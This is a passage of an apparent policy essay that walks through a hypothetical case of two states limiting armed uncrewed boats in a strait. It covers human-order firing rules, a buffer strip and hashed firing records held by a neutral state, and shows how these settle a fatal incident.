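A limit on presence is better on the first three counts, but navies whose patrols support their claims may refuse to leave the whole strait empty. If they accept an empty strip along the middle line and a rule elsewhere that boats fire only on a human order, the strip also helps observers judge whether the firing rule is being kept. They cannot see this directly, but boats repeatedly entering the strip are a sign that their owner may be breaking the firing rule too.

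### One limit from announcement to incident

Imagine a strait between a northern and a southern state. On 1 March the northern government publishes a statement with a list of coordinates and these terms:

- No northern uncrewed boat in the strait will fire at a crewed vessel unless an officer has ordered that shot.
- Armed uncrewed boats will stay at least three nautical miles from the middle line. They will carry an orange band and broadcast their position.
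- The navy will send a hash of the record to a neutral state within a minute of any shot. If the southern state objects, the navy will hand over the record within 72 hours.
- The limit lasts until 30 days after the government announces its end, or until the southern state attacks.

The neutral state takes the place of a treaty organisation. Altmann suggests such a trusted intermediary for states that want to use sealed records before any treaty exists. The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than the months he allows in wartime, because a crisis could turn into a war within those months.

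On 15 March the southern government announces the same firing rule and three-mile distance. It refuses to send hashes because its admirals do not want foreign equipment attached to their consoles. The northern government could reject this as unequal, but it accepts because it gains more from the empty strip than it loses by being more open.

By June, southern radar has logged 14 approaches by northern boats to closer than three miles. Most lasted a few minutes and happened in strong currents. The two navies agree by radio to treat any approach shorter than ten minutes as a navigation error, which prevents quarrels like those over open gun ports in Korea.

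On the night of 14 June, a northern boat's engine fails and the current carries the boat to two miles from the middle line. A southern patrol boat comes within 300 metres to look at it. At 02:12:09 the northern boat fires a burst that kills a southern sailor.

The southern crew's video shows that the burst came 0.8 seconds after they switched on a searchlight. The boat was also a mile inside the forbidden strip. The southern navy concludes that a machine mistook the light for an attack, and prepares to sink any northern boat that approaches its ships.

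Within an hour the neutral state reports that it received a hash at 02:12:31, with an order timed at 02:12:07. The order came about a second before the searchlight, so the quick reaction was a coincidence. This does not prove that a person gave the order, but it gives the southern government a reason to wait for the record.

The northern navy hands the record over on 16 June, and the hash matches. The video shows an operator warning the patrol boat by radio, then aiming a burst ahead of its bow just as the boat turned into the line of fire. Southern experts compare this with their own video, and the boats' movements match in both. The hash arrived 22 seconds after the shot, which is too soon for people to have faked a record. The scheme cannot rule out that software faked one automatically.

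By releasing the record, the northern government has shown that it kept its rule on firing, but also that an officer, not a fault, caused the sailor's death. If it had withheld the record, it could have blamed a malfunction. For a state whose software had fired, the record would support its claim of an accident but prove that it broke the limit. In both cases the weapon's owner has a motive to withhold the record, so the two governments need to agree in advance that a missing record counts as a breach.

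The southern government demands compensation and a trial for the officer. It also cancels the order to sink approaching boats, since one officer's bad shot is no reason to think that the other northern boats will fire by themselves. If no hash had arrived, the government would have had to assume that they might. A broken radio link would not have excused a missing hash, because a boat without a link was not supposed to fire at all.
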